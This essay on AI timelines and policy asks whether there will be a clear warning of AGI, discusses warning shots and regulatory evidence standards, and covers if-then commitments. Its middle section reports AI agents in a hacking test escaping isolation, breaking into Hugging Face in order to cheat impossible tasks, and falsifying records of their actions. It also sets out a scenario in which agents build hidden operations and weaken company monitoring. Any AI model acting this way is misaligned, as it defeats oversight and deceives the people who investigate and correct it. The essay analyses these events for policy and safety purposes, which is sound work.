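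Unlike the student, the employee also has influence that she could lose by waiting. Colleagues listen to her, she knows how the company makes decisions, and she may see results before outsiders do. But she might move to another team, or her employer might fall behind. If influence halves every 2.8 years, as Cook guessed, she would lose about 40% of hers by waiting two years to use it.

She may still have good reason to leave. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at frontier AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and wants to fund them. But a founder loses access to the company's models and colleagues, and may not get the job back. She should compare what she could build outside the company with the influence she would lose by leaving. The student should compare the next year of study with a specific job offer.

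The forecast would have to change a great deal before the employee and the student acted alike. At 4% a year, close to Ord's figure, the employee should still act soon, because her influence fades much faster than her skills improve. At 17%, close to Kokotajlo's figure in early 2026, the student should still keep learning if the 30% estimate is right. That changes once the student's learning slows, which for many people happens before the end of a long degree.

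## Will there be a clear warning that it is time to act?

Many people plan to keep studying, saving or recruiting until transformative AI is clearly close, and then act. Cook and Corlouer gave the funder in their model a warning that was certain, but real funders, companies and governments would have to recognise the warning themselves, and would also want to know that others had recognised it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that such a clear moment will never come. Other people hope that a smaller disaster will shock the world into acting. OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, which tested that hope.

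### What a fire alarm does

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. The alarm is much weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire.

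Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Someone responded in only 38% of these groups, compared with the roughly 98% (1 − 0.25³) expected if each student had been as likely to respond as a student alone.

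The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and decides that nothing is wrong. Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and thought the effect was too large to be due to chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to dispute. When DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, he saw evidence that AI techniques were becoming more general, but anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought. Nobody could dispute AGI itself, but by then it would be late to start preparing. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who need an alarm before they act will wait, at best, until it is "too late to help much".

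One reader objected that people also obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so a fairly arbitrary milestone could serve as an alarm if people had agreed on and practised their response beforehand.

### Why experts may not see it coming

Yudkowsky also argued that experts misjudge breakthroughs shortly before they happen. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People who knew less than Wright or Fermi were even less likely to foresee these breakthroughs.

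He thought AI researchers were especially prone to this mistake because they judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels. Their tools keep improving, so a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week roughly what the whole field had struggled to do five years earlier. But researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is still hard, so their work never feels easy.

At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that no system would score 80% to 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, where the best result was then 50% to 60%. Within months, a paper reported about 70%. Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which one group of researchers gave a median of 44 years until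 machines could do every task better than people, while another group gave 121 years until machines could do every occupation. A reader suggested a less damning explanation for the gap. The second group had first estimated dates for individual occupations, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for all of them.

Yudkowsky chose the examples of Wright and Fermi because the experts were wrong. He conceded that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, but he did not count how often. Fermi was also 90% confident that a chain reaction would not happen, and the remaining 10% chance was already a good reason to prepare for one.

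A reader of the essay showed that even a perfect forecaster might give no warning. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if AGI needs one lucky insight that could come in any year, a good forecast of the wait will not get shorter as AGI approaches. But Metaculus's average forecast of the wait has fallen sharply since 2017, which suggests that forecasters were learning from visible progress.

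That shift also counts against part of Yudkowsky's prediction. He expected that saying AGI might be 10 or 15 years off would become acceptable only very near the end. Such forecasts have been ordinary for several years, and many people now call them long timelines. He also equated AI that seems "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" with AGI, and a later reader asked whether ChatGPT therefore qualified. But he was right that experts would keep disagreeing, as they still did in late 2026.

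### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the survey that Yudkowsky cited, replied in 2021 that people often act on risks without anything like a fire alarm, and that evidence can build gradually until it persuades enough of them. The AI safety field fits her description, since it grew quickly from 2022 to 2025 although no single event had settled the argument about timelines.

Her reply is more convincing for actions that people can take alone. A student can move into safety research without waiting for anyone else, so gradual persuasion works well for building a field. But a company that stops training its best model needs some confidence that its competitors will stop too, and a government that signs a treaty needs the same confidence about other governments. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for these joint actions, because each party has to know what the others believe.

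The AI researcher Oren Etzioni also argues for patience, because he expects certain achievements to give warning well before human-level AI, like canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the EA Forum, replies that this helps only if there is ample time between those achievements and AGI. People can also always decide afterwards that an achievement was easier than it looked, as Yudkowsky described with AlphaGo.

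### The hope placed in warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. A real event feels different from an argument, so a warning shot might work where forecasts fail. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives a personal example. The writer knew that his diet was unhealthy but changed it only after a routine blood test, though he learned little from it that he didn't already know.

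Early writers on AI risk often doubted there would be warning shots, because they expected AI to go from seeming safe to being unstoppable very quickly. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such a sudden jump now looks less likely, since real systems have uneven abilities and may misbehave while they are still too weak to do much damage. It adds that almost nobody is working out what to do when that happens. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that, for a warning to be clear enough, developers would have to catch a model subverting security in a way that made sense only if it was misaligned and trying to escape.

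People may explain an incident away. The essayist Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what one person sees as a warning, another may see as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought this had already happened when they wrote *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models then did so in laboratory tests, though rarely and in contrived settings, and the response was "a collective shrug". After that, each slightly worse case seemed like old news. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* gives examples from outside the laboratory. In one, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, and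 the piece says the press barely covered it.

A developer may also fix the problem behind an incident too narrowly. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to its probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies can't do the same, because nobody understands in detail why a model behaves as it does. The companies instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

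People may also respond to a warning with the wrong measure. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares point to COVID-19, which made the whole world think about pandemics but did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also note that the United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. An AI incident could similarly produce a strong response, but only if officials with a plan were already in place. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) makes a similar point about individuals. ChatGPT alarmed Holly Elmore because she had spent years working out what such a system would mean, and most people had not.

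*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay by supporters of a halt to frontier AI development, combines these points into eight conditions for an effective warning shot. The event has to happen, and early enough for people to respond. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, turn against further AI development, and have a workable policy ready. The essay argues that cyberattacks are unlikely to turn people against AI development, because the natural response to an AI attacker is to buy AI for defence.

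Splitting success into eight conditions can make it look less likely than it is, a problem Yudkowsky has pointed out with dividing any event into too many steps. If each condition had an independent 80% chance, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. But the conditions are related, since a sudden and visceral event is more likely to turn people against AI. An incident that fails to meet one condition can also still change something.

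### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards removed. It had tried to isolate the agents (copies of the models working on their own) from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Starting on 11 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

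Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

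Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers assessed, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions.

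The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, though it was often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, where the behaviour began.

OpenAI described those events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Agents had started leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the system and allowed testing to resume, but the leaders in charge did not know about the messages. OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble about seven weeks before the alert of 19 July.

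The cause seems to be different from that in the smoke-filled room experiment, though the inaction looks similar. Latané and Darley's students could all see the smoke and were afraid of overreacting. By OpenAI's account, the people there who had seen the warning signs were not the people who could stop the tests. A company can fix that with better reporting, but Yudkowsky's problem would remain even if everyone had the same information.

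### Was it only a badly isolated test?

There is a good case that the incident showed poor isolation and little else. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, given some of them tasks with no solution, and left them connected to a shared service that could reach the internet. It was not running the monitoring it used on many other systems. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test it designed afterwards, the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

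The agents also showed no sign of wanting to harm anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A commenter on the EA Forum wondered why OpenAI hadn't just unplugged the machines from the internet. Another thought "rogue" was the wrong word for a system trying very hard to complete its task.

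These points explain the incident but are less reassuring about the next one. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, and the agents defeated it by finding previously unknown flaws. The behaviour had also appeared in training weeks before the hacking tests, and both cheating and forbidden communication became more common as training went on. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and went ahead anyway. Others refused to take part, which suggests that the task did not make the attack inevitable.

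A hundredfold reduction is large, but as a rough illustration, it would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent set up the main message board. Companies will also keep testing dangerous abilities with safeguards removed, because they need to know what a model can do without them. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents can defeat ordinary isolation in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, but weak evidence that ordinary ChatGPT users face the same danger. It also doesn't show that the models sought power for its own sake.

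Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in a personal capacity. She said that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to establish a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. It could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and a takeover might follow. One commenter doubted that most routes to a takeover would be open so soon, and another clarified that her six-month estimate covered only the first step, establishing the operation.

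Her "halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. But the falsified records and the extent of the cooperation support her main worry, that agents trying to deceive human investigators might leave much less evidence. Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It moved staff to security and alignment, tightened isolation, and started training models to stop safely when a task is broken. It began requiring monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools.

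One of OpenAI's new rules resembles a fire alarm. When a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer who stops an expensive experiment need not fear looking foolish, because they are following the rule.

Outside the company, people drew conflicting lessons. Hugging Face first complained that safeguards on leading commercial models had blocked it from using them to analyse the attack's malicious code, so it had used an open Chinese model instead. Before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was responsible, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers and that open models were the fastest way to provide them. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*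 predicts this response to cyberattacks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent the week after the disclosure in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, thought the attack had exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. METR asked for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its root causes. It thought a full investigation might take weeks or months and should check whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, one reader of METR's report wanted the law to make companies accept investigators after serious incidents and give them the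 kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

The table applies the eight conditions to the incident. The grades are rough judgements based on what was public by the end of August.

| Condition | How the incident did |
|---|---|
| It happens | Met |
| Early enough to respond | Probably met, though Cotra expects much more dangerous behaviour within months |
| Visceral | Weak: a breach at a technology company, with no disruption to daily life |
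| Sudden | Met: the attack on Hugging Face lasted only days |
| Unexpected | Mixed: the scale astonished Cotra, while Toner thought a hack was a matter of time |
| People blame AI | Met: OpenAI said its own models did it |
| People turn against further development | Mixed: OpenAI slowed some training, but others wanted wider access to capable models |
| A policy is ready | Partly met: METR had a proposal, but it needed companies or governments to adopt it |

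By this measure, the incident worked as a warning shot for OpenAI, which changed expensive parts of its research within weeks. OpenAI had a strong incentive to act because its agents had also broken into its own systems. The incident worked much less well as a public alarm. People could use the same facts to argue for slower development, more open models or a quicker release, so it did not create the shared understanding that Yudkowsky thought an alarm must create.

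Later evidence is also mixed. Gray Swan's tracker found a low rate of cheating in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is encouraging because cheating drove the July attack. But there is no earlier result to compare it with, so it isn't clear that OpenAI's remedies were responsible. METR later spent far longer inside Anthropic than the six days it had spent at OpenAI, but it was there to measure the pace of AI progress, not to investigate an incident. Specialists still disagreed about how close the danger was, and Christiano's six-month warning remained an outlier.

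## How much evidence should governments have before they act?

If incidents like the Hugging Face breach don't settle how dangerous AI is, governments have to decide how sure they need to be before they regulate. Some researchers want lawmakers to avoid imposing heavy obligations until there is good evidence of harm. Others reply that much of this evidence will never appear unless governments first pass laws to get it.

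### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: AI can improve suddenly, while evidence about its risks builds slowly. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits may be unprepared or no longer able to reduce the risk. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added that early measures can be hard to undo, even after a government learns that they were a mistake. The reports don't recommend policies, so they don't settle whether acting too early or too late is worse.

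The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3. The model did very well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought was out of reach, and he added a note about this to the report. A legislator reading the note had strong evidence that AI was improving but almost none about what harm o3 might do, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew what it could do in practice.

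Waiting doesn't reliably provide the missing evidence, because much of it is hard to get at any time. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which extra training to sound warm raised language models' error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, with mistakes such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but the models scored about as well as others on standard tests. Some models also underperform when researchers test them for dangerous abilities. Companies keep their training data private and use internal models more capable than the ones they sell. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so few outsiders can repeat the training to check the results.

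### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that at this point "control has become costly and slow".

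Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite this dilemma tend to neglect the remedies Collingridge offered. He advised societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep several technical options open, and to prefer many small units to a few large ones that depend on expensive infrastructure. AI has developed in nearly the opposite way. A handful of models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all these services, and fixing it may disrupt them too.

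*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that governments often caught up with new technologies despite the dilemma. They made manufacturers clean up their cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the roads. Estimated deaths from pollution by American coal power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, partly because of tighter controls. Regulators did best where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with smoke, or where a few competent organisations ran all the dangerous equipment, as in aviation and nuclear power.

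AI partly fits the second pattern, since only a few companies train the most capable models. But the article lists new causes of harm and vaguely defined, widely useful capabilities among the hardest things to regulate, and AI has both. Letting regulation catch up later also works only if the damage builds gradually and people can repair it, which is reasonable to expect of AI-generated fraud but not of an AI takeover.

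### The case for demonstrated risk first

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a short statement published on 24 September 2024, 17 academics argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good.

The signatories wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, but a search engine finds the same instructions just as quickly, restricting the chatbot would do little for public safety. The signatories also pointed out that American and European rules applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and that no solid evidence supported the chosen thresholds.

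Marginal risk is a good test for existing AI systems because it keeps people from blaming AI for dangers that were already there, but it is much less useful for systems that nobody has built. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the risk from AGI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, nobody can be confident that the risk is low either, so governments have reason to distrust precise numbers but not to assume that waiting is safe.

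### The case that a high bar serves delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is a biased sample. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers at all. The paper quotes legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault may help an opposing lawyer in court.

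Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the methods industries have used to resist regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 a critic of climate policy wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They present these alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also report that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had ties to companies that AI laws might affect, and that the statement did not disclose them.

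The comparison shows that people with something to lose can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong in this case. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so by 1965 the tobacco industry was resisting existing evidence. No comparable finding exists for AI takeover. It is fair to criticize the undisclosed ties, but they don't refute the statement, and several of its proposals would put new duties on the same companies.

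Ozone depletion is a better precedent, which Casper and colleagues also cite. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave them a reason to look for it. The case for acting early on AI likewise depends on predictions plausible enough to justify an organised search for evidence.

### What both sides would require now

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them test for dangers and report the results. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, since process rules are how a government gets better evidence.

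The disagreement between Casper and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues is narrower than it first appears. The 2024 statement supports research on transparency requirements, a possible register of capable models, adversarial testing in laboratories, and reports of harm after release. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, including all of these as well as risk assessments by outsiders and protection for whistleblowers. They dislike the statement's vagueness about who must do what, because a company could endorse every item and still oppose each actual bill.

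The two sides have since moved closer. All 17 signatories and three others wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. They now held that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts should prompt governments to seek evidence faster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar compromise for research. It separates risks that developers should address immediately from those they can defer until more is known about the relevant capabilities.

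A short calculation explains why the same evidence can justify one rule and not another. Suppose a rule brings a net benefit *b* if the danger is real and a net cost *c* if it isn't, and *p* is the probability that it is real. The rule is worth having when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

The amount of evidence a government needs before acting depends on the AI law it is considering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a duty to report incidents has a net benefit of 19 if the danger is real and a cost of 1 if it isn't. The duty is then worthwhile once the danger is more than 5% likely. If a ban on releasing certain models has a net benefit of 70 if the danger is real and a cost of 30 if it isn't, the threshold is 30%. Someone who puts the danger at 10% should support the reporting duty and oppose the ban.

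Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks, which is plausible for a company that spends billions on computing. But process rules can still disappoint, because a required report contains only what the company's tests can detect. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well risk management practices work. A government that collects reassuring reports based on poor tests may be less cautious than one that knows it has no information.

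When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, most governments had barely begun to act. They judged that the EU had nine of their 15 measures in full and five in part. Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one measure in force, an institute to study AI risks.

### California's two attempts

California first tried the demanding approach with SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill also contained process rules, including yearly outside audits from January 2026, incident reports within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers.

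Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, five days after the academics' statement. He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people would use the models. He also wanted rules "rooted in science and fact". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, had reported a sudden increase in calls for evidence-based policy during the debate, many of them from people who doubted that AI could be catastrophic.

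The evidence of extreme danger was thin at the time. That month OpenAI had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium", but nobody had shown that a model could help cause mass casualties. The lack of strong evidence was a reasonable objection to the ban on risky releases but a poor one to the audits and incident reports. The veto stopped those too, although they would have produced some of the missing evidence.

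Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who also co-wrote the *Science* article. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended transparency, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. They also warned that the chance to set up effective rules might not last.

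Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. By then, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies had acted on inconclusive evidence, which the state had declined to do a year before. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. It has no general ban on risky releases and does not require outside audits.

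### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which let the state check a developer's account of its own safety work. This addresses the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues complained about, but the audits start in 2028, about two years later than those in SB 1047 would have.

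The EU has gone furthest, but it delayed some of its rules after passing them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act became law in 2024. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing, where the possible harms were fairly familiar. These duties were to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively.

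The main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and some national authorities weren't ready, rather than a lack of evidence about harm. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for the risks of transformative AI, had already begun in August 2025.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Safety plans, no release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, outside audits, incident reports | Audits from January 2026 |
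| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Audits | 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, data checks, record-keeping, human oversight | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### How a late decision becomes no decision

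If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, New York's law will apply in time, but Illinois's audits and the EU's high-risk duties probably will not. If slower forecasts such as Ord's are right, all of these laws will probably be in force years before transformative AI arrives.

The dates also show how long legislation takes. SB 53 took about 12 months from its introduction to its first day in force, though much of the preparatory work had already been done for SB 1047. The RAISE Act took about 22 months, and the EU's first high-risk duties will have taken about six years and seven months. The table assumes that a legislature introduced a bill in January 2026 and worked at each of these speeds. The last two columns give the chance, interpolated from the forecasts in Ord's *Broad Timelines*, that the AI each forecaster has in mind arrives before the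 law applies.

| Speed | Law applies from | Ord | Kokotajlo, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2027 | under 10% | about 10% |
| RAISE Act | November 2027 | under 10% | 10–28% |
| EU high-risk duties | August 2032 | about 27% | about 60% |

Waiting for evidence adds to these times. Suppose the first convincing proof of danger appears 18 months before transformative AI does. A legislature that started then and worked as fast as California did on SB 53 would have its law in force six months before transformative AI arrived. At New York's speed, the law would take effect four months after, and at the EU's speed, five years after. A government that insists on proof therefore assumes, perhaps without realising it, that the proof will come well before the danger.

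Legislatures can move faster in an emergency. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. But a vote doesn't create trained auditors, reliable tests or agreed standards, and the EU missed its deadlines for regulating AI because some of these weren't ready. A government that is not ready to restrict AI can still pay for this groundwork, much of which would be useful whatever the evidence later shows.

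### Acting early and correcting mistakes

A government needs less evidence to adopt a rule it can easily undo, for the same reason that option value favours reversible precautions. In the earlier example, the ban was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 30%. If the government would repeal the ban soon enough to avoid half the harm of a mistaken ban, *c* falls from 30 to 15 and the threshold falls to about 18%.

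A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, is the most direct way to make them look at the evidence again. It also puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to keep the rule. But the rule may lapse when it is most needed, because legislators run out of time or a majority opposes it. For AI, a period of two or three years seems sensible, since a much longer one could outlast the technology the rule was written for.

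Scheduled reviews are gentler because the rule stays in force while officials examine it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The law defines those models by the computation used to train them. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be very capable. California's legislature has to act on any recommendation, whereas the European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold itself. The Commission's method is faster but gives elected legislators less say.

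A government can also pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. The 2024 statement called for a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a particular model capability or a proven harm, with possible responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever appear might still agree on what to do if it does. For example, a law could require outside audits of every developer once an independent laboratory found that any model could carry out a major cyberattack unaided. This would remove most of the legislative delay, though the auditors would still have to be ready. Companies have made similar promises, using thresholds they set themselves.

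A law that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain capability depends on someone noticing that it has. If the developer runs the tests, it has a reason not to find the capability, and even an honest developer could miss it if the model underperforms during testing. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a stricter alternative, in which developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Uncertainty then counts against the developer. But if nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, the requirement could amount to a ban, which would need a stronger justification.

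The main objection to these devices is that temporary rules tend to stay. Several surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act were due to end in December 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, and some lasted until 2020. Agencies and compliance firms come to depend on a rule, and large companies may support it once they have paid to comply, because it burdens smaller rivals. But the American ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years. In AI, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, which removed the basis for a planned requirement to report on powerful models and the computing behind them. No new evidence about AI had prompted this, so supporters of early rules have as much reason to worry as opponents do, because good rules may be lost.

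The objection weakens the case for early substantive rules but doesn't defeat it. If there is only an even chance that legislators would repeal a mistaken ban, the expected loss from such a ban in the example rises from 15 to 22.5, and the threshold rises from about 18% to 24%, still below the 30% for a permanent ban. For a reporting duty with a threshold of 5%, permanence hardly matters, and a sunset clause could even do harm by cutting off the records legislators would need to decide whether to renew the duty.

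## Can developers commit in advance to act when a danger threshold is crossed?

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take specific measures if one of its models shows a specified dangerous capability. AI developers have made such promises since 2023. People who disagree about when the danger will come can still support these commitments, just as they can support a law that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified capability.

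### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Each commitment names a dangerous capability, which he called a tripwire, and needs tests to show whether a model has it. The commitment also states which safeguards the developer must have in place if a model has the capability, and what the developer will do if they aren't ready, which is usually to delay.

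Karnofsky's main example concerned chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model that can give an attacker enough help to have a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He imagined an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

In the ideal test, people like this would try to make a weapon with the model's help, and researchers would compare them with a group working without it. Nobody could run that experiment safely. Researchers can give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive, and the one randomized trial used models from mid-2025. More often, they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers badly probably can't substitute for an expert, but a good score is mostly a sign that the developer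 needs harder tests.

If a model crosses the tripwire, its developer must reliably prevent determined attackers from getting such advice from it. The developer must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show that the capability is close.

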